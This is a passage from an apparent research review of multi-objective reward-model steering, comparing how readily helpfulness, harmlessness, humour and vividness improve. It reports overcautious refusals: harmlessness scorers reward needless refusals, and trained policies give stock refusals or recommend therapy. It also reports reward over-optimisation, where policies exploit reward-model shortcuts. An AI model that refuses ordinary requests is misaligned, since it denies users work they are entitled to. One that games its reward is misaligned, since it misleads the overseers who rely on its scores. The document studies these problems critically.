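When the amounts sum to one, this is the same as Rewarded Soups. Unlike Rewarded Soups, it also lets a user apply both changes at full strength, or adjust the amount of one without changing the other. But the interference that training avoided returns when both vectors are added to one network. Adding the harmlessness vector still changes helpfulness, by roughly as much as the two directions overlap.

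Neither remedy changes the requests in the prompts or how the reward models rank replies. Changing the data can remove a conflict between qualities. Huang and colleagues did this by rewriting prompts so that a good reply had to be both safe and helpful, but this replaced the original requests. A reply to a request for bomb-making instructions still can't be both harmless and fully helpful.

Data that mix both kinds of request can also teach a model when each quality should take priority. On XSTest, joint training produced the only models that distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones reasonably well, although Tanwar and Atanasova present it mainly as a source of interference. Part of these models' drop in refusal accuracy occurred because they no longer refused almost everything.

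## Whether larger models narrow the differences

Most of the steering experiments used policies of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their reward models were usually smaller. The differences between humour, helpfulness and harmlessness could therefore come from the models' small size and disappear with scale. They could also come from the training data or from people's tastes, in which case extra parameters wouldn't help much.

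Enlarging the policy has different effects from enlarging the reward model. Agnihotri and colleagues, for instance, varied the size of the policy's base model but kept the same three small reward models.

Whether the differences narrow also depends on whether they are measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose that at equal KL a small policy gains 1.0 standard deviation in harmlessness and 0.4 in vividness, while a large policy gains 0.5 and 0.2. The absolute difference halves from 0.6 to 0.3 because the large policy gains less on both qualities, perhaps because it started out better. Vividness still gains only 40% as much as harmlessness, so it is no easier to improve relative to harmlessness in the large policy than in the small one.

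### Predictions

If the starting model causes the differences, a larger policy should reduce them by writing rare kinds of text more often. Suppose it writes a good joke in 1% of replies instead of 0.1%. Making the joke certain then takes 4.6 nats of KL divergence instead of 6.9, and best-of-16 sampling has a 15% chance of including one instead of 1.6%. A polite refusal that already appears in 20% of replies has much less room to become more common, so the gap between humour and politeness should partly close.

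If the reward model causes the differences between qualities, a larger policy should change little because it can exploit the same shortcuts. A larger reward model might tell a joke from casual banter, which would narrow the differences by making the humour score harder to raise and removing its unfair advantage.

Human disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be, whatever its size. If 60% of people prefer one joke to another, no reward model can predict a random person's choice more than 60% of the time. Accuracy can keep rising for qualities that people agree about, so larger models could even widen the differences in accuracy between qualities.

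Whether a larger model should reduce competition between qualities depends on the cause of the competition. Size can't help where no reply could satisfy both qualities. But if a small network lacks the capacity to learn two qualities at once, a larger one should learn both better.

| Explanation | Larger policy | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Differences narrow | Little change |
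| Reward model | Little change | Differences narrow, if the data contradict the shortcuts |
| Human disagreement | Little change | Little change, or wider differences |
| Competition | Narrower only where capacity was the problem | Narrower only where capacity was the problem |

### Learning two qualities in one reward model

The capacity prediction has the best evidence. Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each increase in size, by a factor of about four, added roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy on their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The trends were somewhat more regular when they modelled either quality alone.

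One experiment tested how far the two qualities interfered by fixing the training set at 42,000 comparisons and varying the share about harmlessness from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Reward models trained on only one quality did far worse than chance on the other. When the data included both, the larger models were much less sensitive to the exact mixture. Their average accuracy rose steeply as soon as the data included some of the second quality and then stayed fairly flat, whereas the smaller models had a more distinct peak near the middle.

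Bai and colleagues also changed how much the harmlessness data counted in training:

loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

Raising λ, the weight on harmlessness, from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. The paper suggests that a reward model may in effect first classify the request as reasonable or harmful, then score the reply on that basis. A larger model would classify requests better, so emphasising one quality would reduce its accuracy on the other less.

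Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models, and their results partly confirm this. The last column of the table below is the average accuracy of the two single-quality models minus the accuracy of the model trained on both qualities.

| Base model | Parameters | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both | Loss from joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6.1 points |
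| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4.0 points |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | **1.0 point** |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 4.8 points |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | **5.9 points** |

In the SmolLM2 family, the loss almost disappears at 1.7 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 family, it shrinks and then grows again. The jointly trained GPT-2 large models varied far more between random seeds than the others, so one poor run could account for much of that growth. Even so, the loss is about the same for GPT-2 at 774 million parameters as for SmolLM2 at 135 million, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of the loss.

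Tanwar and Atanasova's evidence that shared neurons pull in opposite directions comes from averages over all six base models, so the averages don't show whether the conflict eases with size. Joint training lowered the largest SmolLM2 model's accuracy by only a point, so either the conflict was milder in that model or the model compensated for it.

Capacity can't be the only issue, however. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy didn't fall on any of the three. The difficulty was therefore specific to helpfulness and harmlessness, which often require opposite judgments.

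### A larger model can learn the wrong lesson better

The standard harmlessness scorer learned only from harmlessness comparisons, and its tendency to reward refusals is one of the main reasons to suspect the reward models. Results from the single-quality models suggest that a larger scorer may reward refusals more indiscriminately, although one might expect the opposite.

On XSTest's harmless requests, where the right choice is to answer, the harmlessness-only models built on GPT-2 were correct 6.7%, 6.0% and 3.2% of the time, from smallest to largest. For SmolLM2, the figures were about 8.3%, 6.0% and 4.4%; the first is calculated from the published average over all six base models. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell with model size in both families, though only by a few points. On dangerous requests, the largest model in each family was correct more than 99% of the time.

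The comparisons used to train the harmlessness scorer almost never penalise a refusal, and a larger model fits its training data more closely. Replacing GPT-2 large with a much larger network trained on the same comparisons might therefore make the scorer favour unnecessary refusals even more, which is what people complain about. Adding comparisons in which the refusal is the worse response would address the cause.

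For helpfulness, increasing model size somewhat reduced reliance on a shortcut. One adversarial test pairs a good answer with a reply to a similar but different request, which can look just as helpful. The jointly trained SmolLM2 models chose correctly about 21% of the time at 135 million parameters, 16% at 360 million and 30% at 1.7 billion. The largest model's score was still well below chance, although it was right 97% of the time on an easy set of ordinary chat comparisons. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 18% and 22% on the adversarial test.

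### How reward-model size changes the outcome of training

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is less important than what happens when a policy trains against it. The best-known measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The experiment went as follows:

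1. The 6-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking its higher-scoring reply as preferred.
2. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these labels. The rest served as a test set.
3. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters was the starting point for best-of-n sampling and for PPO, with one of the smaller reward models supplying the score.
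4. The gold model scored the results, and the researchers tracked its score as the KL from the starting model grew.

In step four, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For PPO, with d for the square root of the KL, the curve was close to

gold gain = d · (α − β · ln d)

The coefficient α sets the initial climb, and β sets how quickly the benefit wears off. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β · d. Gao and colleagues found that α could be the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

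A small change in β has a large effect. With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90, at a KL of 20 nats. Lowering β to 0.16 raises the peak to 1.34 and moves it to 70 nats. The larger reward model, with the lower β, hardly changes the early part of training, but it lets the policy train for much longer before the text gets worse.

Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with real human comparisons. They trained policies of seven sizes, each once against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and once against a reward model of its own size. The policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest one.

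Both results are consistent with small reward models having weaknesses that can be exploited during training. But the second explanation requires that a larger reward model takes more away from humour than from helpfulness, and neither result shows this because both are based on overall scores.

More parameters also don't make up for a lack of data. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models didn't pass this threshold with noticeably less data, but they generally improved faster after it. This is a problem for humour and other qualities with small datasets. Humor Arena's 2,543 comparisons are barely above the threshold. The gold model's labels were also always consistent, whereas people's judgments of jokes are not, so a humour reward model trained in this way would probably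 need more than 2,000 comparisons.

There is little evidence on how disagreement affects reward models of different sizes. The accuracy of Bai and colleagues' reward models kept rising with size on helpfulness and harmlessness, so neither had clearly reached a limit that disagreement would impose. Their largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers. That could happen if it learned the typical crowdworker's judgement rather than individual quirks. There is no comparable series of models for humour, where the third explanation predicts that accuracy will stop rising early.

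### Larger policies have less to gain

Gao and colleagues also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, using the same reward model for both. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger policy might have been expected to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. The gap between the small reward model's score and the gold model's score was also nearly the same for both policies. The pattern held with a reward model of 12 million parameters and with one of 3 billion.

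As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, two policies are too few to establish a trend, but a later experiment points in the same direction. Li, Chang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the GRM-llama-3B reward raised the larger policy's grade about two thirds as much as the smaller one's. The two rewards that lowered grades also lowered the larger policy's grade less. A ceiling on the five-point scale might explain the smaller gain but not the smaller loss.

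Bai and colleagues' results look different at first. They plotted reward against the square root of the KL for all seven policies trained with the 52-billion-parameter reward model. The lines were roughly parallel, so large and small policies gained about the same reward at a given KL. Under the earlier approximation for an ideal optimiser, gain ≈ √(2 · KL · V), such a line has slope √(2V), where V is the variance of the reward among the starting model's replies. Parallel lines therefore suggest that V was similar at every size.

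The two findings are compatible because one concerns the reward model's own score over much of training and the other the highest gold score a policy reached. But Bai and colleagues' lines count against a simple version of the first explanation, in which larger policies move further because their replies vary more in quality. The lines don't show what happens to a rare quality, because a policy could write ten times as many good jokes without much change in the variance of a score that mostly measures helpfulness and harmlessness.

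Some of the apparent effect of policy size may instead be an effect of unfamiliar text. Almost all the comparisons used to train these reward models came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so text from a much smaller policy was unlike anything in the training data. The smaller policies were also harder to train stably.

Larger policies may also produce replies that are harder for the reward model to rank correctly. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages, as their models improved. One reward model trained on all of the data was right on 74% of test pairs from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. As replies get better, the differences between them get subtler. If the reward model can no longer identify the more vivid of two good descriptions, the policy could seem unable to improve at vividness.

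### Comparing individual qualities

Agnihotri and colleagues report a separate score for each quality on five base models. The smallest is phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, and the other four have 7 or 8 billion. They trained each model on two qualities at a time with six methods. The table shows normalised reward scores averaged over the methods.

| Base model | Helpfulness, trained with harmlessness | Harmlessness, trained with helpfulness | Humour, trained with harmlessness | Harmlessness, trained with humour |
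|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| OpenChat-v3.5 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Every score is higher on all four larger models than on phi-1.5, but humour increases least. On average, humour is about 0.10 higher, helpfulness 0.16 higher, and harmlessness 0.14 or 0.18 higher, depending on which quality it is paired with. This doesn't fit the first explanation, under which humour should catch up. However, scores vary by several hundredths between runs, so the order of these increases is uncertain. The increases also can't be treated as gains from training, because the starting scores are again missing.

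Comparing the two harmlessness columns gives a better test. On phi-1.5, harmlessness is about a quarter lower when paired with helpfulness than when paired with humour. On the larger models, the gap is at most about an eighth. Harmlessness conflicts more with helpfulness than with humour, so this suggests the conflict lowers a larger policy's scores less, consistent with the reward-model results.

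Besides size, these models differ in developer and training text, and several had already been trained to follow instructions. Such differences can affect the scores considerably. The four larger models have almost the same number of parameters, but their helpfulness scores range from 0.38 to 0.44, a spread about 40% as large as the average gap between them and phi-1.5.

In the experiments with one reward at a time, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring qualities is 0.34 on Zephyr-7B and 0.26 on Llama-3.1-8B, although the two models are about the same size. A comparison across model families would therefore need to show a change of more than 0.08 before size became the likely cause. Harmlessness also ranked last at both 1.3 and 8 billion parameters on these scorers.

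### Harmlessness and helpfulness at 52 billion parameters

A clear difference between helpfulness and harmlessness remained in one of the largest models in this literature. Bai and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter policy on requests for help and on prompts meant to provoke harm, using a reward model of the same size, and tracked the policy's scores on each kind of prompt separately. Its scores on the harmful prompts reached the upper tail of the scores in the human comparison data, but its scores on requests for help stayed well within the usual range. The researchers concluded that they had pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness still had room to improve.

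As a result, many policies at that stage of the project gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues give an explanation similar to the second one. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a harmful request, so the policy only has to recognise such requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Their data collection made this problem worse because crowdworkers trying to provoke harm continued each conversation from the more harmful of two replies. The data therefore contained plenty of bad replies but few very good responses to harmful requests, such as explaining what is wrong with the request and trying to talk the person out of it.

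This also weakens the comparison of the two scores. If the harmlessness data contain few excellent replies, a reply can reach their upper tail more easily than it can reach the upper tail of the helpfulness data. Part of the difference between the qualities came from the datasets.

The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, without changing model size. They also proposed having crowdworkers choose the best reply to a harmful request, so that a reward model could learn to prefer something better than a refusal. If that works, harmlessness should become harder to maximise, because a stock refusal would no longer earn the highest score.

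### What training does to other abilities

Steering can also lower abilities that have no reward model, but Bai and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on model size. They tested their models before and after training for helpfulness and harmlessness, on benchmarks of general knowledge, science questions, common sense and story completion. The small models got worse, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and did about as well as before when it contained a few. Training also helped large models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the benefit grew with size.

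One reading is that only small networks have to give something up to learn the new behaviour, which would support the capacity version of the fourth explanation. But the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it suited the large policies best. The multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. This applies to most of the steering results on humour and vividness. A trade-off measured in a 7-billion-parameter model may be partly due to that model's limits, which is most plausible when the two qualities are logically compatible. Results from a 52-billion-parameter model from 2022 also don't show how a newer model of the same size would behave, because developers have since changed the data and training methods.

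### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The existing comparisons change several things at once or combine the qualities into one score. A better experiment would vary policy size and reward-model size independently, for each quality:

1. Take one family of language models at four sizes, say 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text.
2. Draw replies from all four, so that no size is unfamiliar to the reward models. Have the same group of people compare them for helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and vividness, with the same number of comparisons for each quality.
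3. Train a reward model for every quality at every size.
4. Optimise every policy against every reward model, stopping at the same KL. This takes 64 training runs, before any repeats.
5. Have new people compare each trained policy's replies with those of its starting model.

The last step needs around 45,000 human judgements, based on the roughly 700 comparisons per run estimated earlier. The prompts must be difficult enough that the largest model doesn't start near the maximum score, or its gains will be small simply because it has little room to improve. The harmlessness set also needs plenty of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that a model that refuses everything scores badly.

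If the first explanation is right, humour and vividness should catch up as the policy grows, whatever the size of the reward model. To test this, people could score a few thousand replies from each starting model to see whether good jokes and vivid descriptions become more common as the models grow. If the second explanation is right, the differences should depend on the reward model's size instead. As reward models grow, the scores for easy qualities should rise less during training, and the remaining gains should agree better with people's choices.

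Measuring competition between qualities requires additional runs that train two together. Six pairs at four sizes make 24 more runs, if the policy and reward model are kept the same size. If the loss from training a pair together shrinks steadily with size, the small networks lacked capacity. If it levels off above zero, the prompts or the people's preferences conflict, and a larger network won't help.

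Disagreement among people would show up in the reward models before any policy is trained. If the humour reward models stop improving between 16 and 64 billion parameters while the harmlessness ones continue to improve, and more comparisons don't help either, differences in people's tastes are probably the limit. Having several people judge the same pairs would test this directly, because how often they agree determines the highest accuracy any single reward model could reach.

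## Whether a higher score means better text

When Chen and colleagues steered a model towards humour, its humour score rose by more than two points on both main prompt sets. The replies may have become funnier, or they may only have become more like the text a small classifier scores as funny. In the second case, the difference between humour and helpfulness comes partly from the scorers, and readers may not notice it.

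### How much of a gain should be real

Even a sound scorer overstates the improvement that people see. Take a scorer's output and people's ratings, measure both in standard deviations among the starting model's replies to one prompt, and suppose they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. An ideal optimiser that raises the scorer's output by g standard deviations then raises people's ratings by ρ · g. Under the same assumption, the correlation determines how often the scorer and the people put two replies in the same order:

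share of pairs in the same order = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

The standard helpfulness model agrees with annotators on 72.6% of its test pairs, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of 0.65. Suppose the humour classifier picks the funnier of two replies 60% of the time, which gives a ρ of 0.31. If steering raises the helpfulness score by one standard deviation and the humour score by two, readers should see gains of 0.65 and 0.62 standard deviations. Comparing the scores alone would make humour seem twice as easy to improve, even though readers would see about the same gain in both.

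This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the steered replies resemble the ones used to measure ρ. If the policy produces text that the scorer overrates, the real gain will be smaller than calculated. It is therefore normal for a gain to shrink to about ρ times its size under a better scorer, but a gain that nearly disappears suggests over-optimisation.

### Scoring the same replies again

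The simplest check is to rescore the same text with a different reward model. Lee and colleagues did this with the replies that each method had already generated for harmlessness and helpfulness, replacing the reward model for each quality. Their own method, MAESTRO, still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. The front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

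Lee and colleagues' explanation is that Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce particular scores written into its prompts, so it depends most on the reward models that produced those scores. That is plausible, but the method already had the lowest hypervolume of five methods on BeaverTails with the original scorers, at 6.60 compared with 10.59 for MAESTRO. The re-scored fronts appear only as plots, so it is hard to tell how much of each method's gain survived.

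On HH-RLHF, when harmlessness had most of the weight, every method's replies got worse on both helpfulness and harmlessness according to the new scorers. The cause was needless refusals, which the original harmlessness model rewards. Its scores had made the same replies appear to trade helpfulness for harmlessness, so part of the measured conflict between the two qualities came from that model.

Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner test. MAESTRO's lead on it is good evidence that its advantage over other methods isn't just a quirk of the scorers used in training. But the ranking of methods can stay the same when the scorer changes, even if one quality keeps most of its gain and another loses most of it. Comparing qualities would require knowing what share of its standardised gain each one keeps.

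The test also left out humour, where the case for re-scoring is strongest. A held-out scorer is also a model, and if it was trained on comparisons similar to those used to train the first scorer, both can make the same mistake. Their agreement would then look like evidence that the text is better when it isn't.

### When a more accurate reward model doesn't help

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how well it guides generation. They steered generation token by token, much as PAD does, using reward models that adapt to individual users.

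They measured three things:

- *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs of finished texts in which the reward model scores the user's choice higher.
- *Policy accuracy* is the same share for the score that the system uses during generation, which combines the reward with the language model's own log-probability.
- *Text quality* is how close the system's output comes to what the user actually wrote.

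Ranking accuracy and policy accuracy were only weakly related. On a dataset of summaries, Kendall's τ between them was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of reward models that are in the same order on both measures, minus the share in the opposite order. In a random pair, the reward model with the higher ranking accuracy would therefore also have the higher policy accuracy only 54% to 66% of the time.

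Adding a reward often made the results worse. Without a reward model, the largest language model in that test, with 1.7 billion parameters, assigned a higher probability to the preferred summary in 64.6% of pairs. Seven of the eight reward models lowered this figure, but LoRE raised it to 81%, so adding a reward can help.

To measure text quality, Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark called Pref-LaMP from the titles that researchers gave their own papers. The system reads an abstract and writes a title, and the score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words it shares with the real one. For the accuracy tests, the rejected option is the real title of a similar paper by someone else. These are some of the results with a language model of 7 billion parameters:

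| Guidance | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.5 |
| PReF, personalised | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| LoRE, personalised | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| One reward model for all users | **85.0%** | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| The same, with the reward averaged over tokens | 84.7% | **78.4%** | 38.9 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt, no reward model | – | – | **48.9** |

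LoRE and the shared reward model differed by almost 20 points in ranking accuracy but produced equally good titles. Rezk and colleagues conclude that ranking accuracy does not predict text quality at all.

The table may also be explained by a reward too weak to change many words. PReF's ranking accuracy is close to guessing, yet its titles are nearly as good, and the unguided model is only half a point behind. Results at other model sizes also fit this explanation. LoRE, the shared reward model and a third method, MPU-Avg, have ROUGE-1 scores within 0.05 of each other at all four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which would be unlikely if the three reward models strongly affected the choice of words. Counting how many of their titles are identical word for word would settle this. If most are, the comparison shows little about the value of accuracy.

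The version that averages the reward over tokens is better evidence, because it clearly changed the text. It combines high ranking accuracy with the highest policy accuracy in the table, yet its titles were 6.5 points worse than those written without guidance, and 8.9 points worse with the smallest language model. The reward alone would have suggested success, because when Rezk and colleagues used this reward model to compare the two sets of titles, it scored the guided ones higher 84% of the time with the largest language model and 98% with the smallest.

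Rezk and colleagues suggest that a single badly scored token can send the rest of a text off course, and a test on finished texts can't detect this. This may matter more for jokes than for titles, because a punchline usually comes last, and a reward model that recognises a good complete joke may still be poor at choosing between two setups. This is conjecture, and Rezk and colleagues list humour among the qualities that still need testing. But PAD also relies on scores for unfinished text, so its reward model's accuracy on complete replies is weak support for its humour gains.

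ROUGE-1 is an imperfect measure of quality because a better title gets a low score if its words differ from the reference. Li, Chang and colleagues found that training on a related measure of word overlap made replies worse. A six-point drop in ROUGE-1 probably reflects a real problem, but a half-point difference means very little.

### The best judge and the best writer

In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores complete replies, which avoids the problem of unfinished text. Accuracy was still a poor guide in an experiment by Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), described in *Beyond Reward Scoring*. They trained models that answer questions about images, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 39,369 pairs of replies. About three quarters of the pairs concern helpfulness and the rest safety.

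Their method, PrefMind, trains two copies of the same model, a Generator and a Critic:

1. The Critic reads a request and two replies, writes a critique and picks the better reply.
2. The Generator reads the critique, makes its own choice and gives the Critic feedback.
3. The Critic revises its choice.
4. If the Generator's choice and the Critic's revised choice both match the human label, the Generator writes an improved version of the preferred reply.
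5. The Critic compares the new reply with the old one without knowing which is which, and the Generator earns a reward if the new one wins.

Both copies also earn rewards for matching the human labels, so the model that writes the replies learns to judge them too.

The table compares the accuracy of each method's judge with the quality of the replies after training. Accuracy is the average over seven sets of comparisons. Reply quality is the average over eight benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 graded the benchmarks that needed a judge.

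| Method | Judge accuracy, 2B / 4B / 8B | Reply quality, 2B / 4B / 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 56.9 / 70.9 / 72.9 |
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 69.8 / **79.8** / 77.7 | 59.2 / 72.0 / 74.7 |
| GRPO with an ordinary reward model | 69.8 / **79.8** / 77.7 | **61.3** / 70.5 / 71.3 |
| Reward model that writes out its reasoning | 63.3 / 73.5 / 69.6 | 56.2 / 71.6 / 74.1 |
| PrefMind | 73.2 / 76.9 / 72.2 | 59.3 / **73.3** / **76.4** |
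| PrefMind, writing replies from scratch | **75.1** / 76.6 / **78.1** | 58.7 / 73.0 / 74.7 |

Zou and colleagues emphasise the result at 4 billion parameters, where the ordinary reward model was the most accurate judge but PrefMind produced the best replies. The same mismatch appears at the other two sizes, where the Critic from the version that writes replies from scratch was the most accurate judge but other methods produced better replies.

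This doesn't show that accuracy is useless, since the methods differ in much more than their judges. PPO and GRPO both optimise an ordinary reward model's score, but their reply quality differs by 1.5 to 3.4 points, more than PrefMind's lead over PPO at the corresponding size. PrefMind also gives its Generator the human-preferred reply when it writes, which the other methods don't do. Zou and colleagues credit the Generator's understanding of *why* people prefer a reply, but having that reply as a draft may explain part of the gain. A cleaner comparison would keep the training algorithm fixed and change only the judge, as Razin and colleagues did. They found that a less accurate reward model with more varied scores trained a policy faster.

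The experiment does contain a sharp example of one quality improving on paper. SIUO is a benchmark of risks that arise from combining an image with a request, and it grades safety and effectiveness separately. These are the percentages at 4 billion parameters:

| | Safe | Effective | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.7 | 92.2 | 40.7 |
| GRPO | **70.7** | 24.0 | 9.6 |
| PrefMind | 50.3 | 89.2 | **43.7** |

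GRPO raised the harmlessness score by 27 points, while PrefMind raised it by less than 7. But after GRPO, fewer than one reply in ten was both safe and effective, down from four in ten. The harmlessness scores may still be perfectly accurate, because refusing more often does avoid harm, but it also makes the replies less useful to almost everyone. Even a perfect harmlessness score therefore can't show whether the text is better overall.

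### Jokes under three kinds of judge

*HumorGen*, which trained a joke-writing model with 7 billion parameters, comes closest to a re-scoring test for humour. Two larger models first wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, mostly headlines or pairs of words, using six comic personas such as a cynic and a lover of wordplay. Llama-3.3-70B then compared the jokes in pairs and ranked each set of 24.

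The researchers first trained the model to imitate the ten highest-ranked jokes for each prompt, then tried two kinds of preference training on the resulting model. DPO used 6,000 pairs, each with one joke from the top five and one from the bottom five. O-GRPO used all 24 jokes and gave the higher-ranked ones more weight.

They then tested 15 models on 400 new prompts with two language models as judges. One was the Llama model that had ranked the training jokes, and the other was Qwen2.5-72B, which was not used to choose them. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

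| Model | Llama as judge | Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 643 | 703 |
| After imitation | 1128 | 1132 |
| After imitation and DPO | 1124 | 1138 |
| After imitation and O-GRPO | 1071 | 1080 |
| GPT-5 | 1336 | 1268 |

Imitation accounts for the whole improvement. The ratings imply that the imitating model beats the original 94% of the time with Llama as judge and 92% with Qwen. DPO lowered the rating by about five points with one judge and raised it by about five with the other, both well within the margin of error.

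The two judges agree closely, putting 98 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.867). The large gain in humour therefore does not appear only with the judge that chose the training jokes. However, Qwen models wrote about half of the candidate jokes and served as the starting point for the student, so the second judge, also a Qwen model, may favour jokes in that style. A smaller finding reversed with the change of judge. A version of the DPO model that reasons before it jokes ranked just below the ordinary one with Llama as judge and just above it with Qwen.

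Preference training seems to add little when it uses the same ranking that picked the jokes for imitation. DPO's pairs came from that ranking, so they contained little new information. The researchers conclude more broadly that preference training adds little once the jokes to imitate are good enough, but new comparisons by people might have taught the model something that Llama's ranking didn't.

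O-GRPO made the jokes worse, and the researchers blame skewed scores, which they think made training concentrate on suppressing weak jokes. Their formula doesn't suppress anything, though. The weight on joke i is

wᵢ = exp(Aᵢ) / (exp(A₁) + … + exp(A₂₄))

where A is the joke's score in standard deviations from the average of its group. Every weight is positive, so the model learns to imitate even the worst joke a little. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the weaker half of the jokes would carry about 16% of the weight. A simpler explanation is that the second stage taught the model jokes that the first stage had deliberately left out.

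Llama's preferences also shaped what counted as better. Jokes from a neurotic persona won 63% of their comparisons, while those from a wordplay-loving persona won 35%. As a result, wordplay made up 31% of the rejected jokes in the DPO data and only 5% of the preferred ones. A reader who loves puns might find the resulting model less funny, and a judge with Llama's preferences would not detect the decline.

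Another result is hard to interpret for the same reason. When the researchers trained their imitating model further on 998 jokes by a professional comedian, its rating with Llama as judge fell from 1128 to 666, about the level of the original model. They argue that stand-up material depends on live delivery. A language model may also prefer jokes written the way language models write them, and only human readers could distinguish the two explanations.

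Three people compared 60 pairs of the jokes without knowing which model had written each one. Llama agreed with their consensus on 58.3% of pairs and with their individual votes 52.4% of the time. The first figure is 35 of 60 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight, although the researchers describe it as well above chance. Showing that a true rate of 58% is better than chance would take roughly 280 pairs.

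This is a hard test of the judge, since the evaluators agreed with one another only slightly more often than Llama agreed with them. Each pair also compared two good jokes, so the test gives no human evidence about the most important improvement here, the jump of more than 400 points between the original model and the trained one. That improvement may well be real, because the original model's jokes could be poor enough for anyone to notice the difference, but so far the only evidence for it comes from two language models.

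The earlier results on stories and vivid description also rely on language-model judges, so they don't show that human readers would find the text more vivid.

### A blind test for each quality

A decisive experiment would apply the same training method to each quality and let people judge the results at equal KL:

1. Start from one language model and train a separate policy for harmlessness, helpfulness, humour and vividness, with the same algorithm and the same prompts. Save each policy at 1, 3 and 10 nats from the starting model.
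2. Generate a reply to every test prompt from each of the 12 saved policies and from the starting model.
3. Score all the replies with the reward models used in training and with a held-out scorer for each quality.
4. Show people each steered reply beside the unsteered one, in random order, without revealing which is which or what the steering was for. Ask one group which reply is funnier, another which is more helpful, and so on. Separate groups prevent a general liking for one reply from colouring the answers on every quality.

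At about 700 comparisons per policy, the main result needs 8,400 human judgements, or 33,600 if people rate every pair on all four qualities. The extra ratings are worth collecting because they would reveal a policy that becomes more harmless only by becoming useless.

If humour's lead in standardised score also appears in human win rates for the same replies, humour really is easier to raise under that method. Otherwise, the lead came from the scorer. Across the three KL levels, over-optimisation would show up as a humour score that keeps rising to 10 nats while its human win rate peaks at 3. The win rate for helpfulness might peak later or not at all.

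Disagreement among judges would pull win rates towards 50%, so a quality with a lower win rate could still be the easier one to improve. For example, if a policy that always wrote the joke most people prefer would win 60% of comparisons, a humour policy that wins 58% has covered four fifths of the distance from chance to its limit. If the equivalent limit for helpfulness is 80%, a helpfulness policy that wins 65% has covered half. Several people should therefore judge a subset of pairs, to show how high the win rate for each quality could go.

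A simpler version could start without any training. Researchers who have published steering results could send their existing steered and unsteered replies to blind raters, beginning with humour. Those policies would differ in KL, so the ratings couldn't rank the qualities fairly, but they would at least show whether raters found the replies with much higher humour scores funnier.
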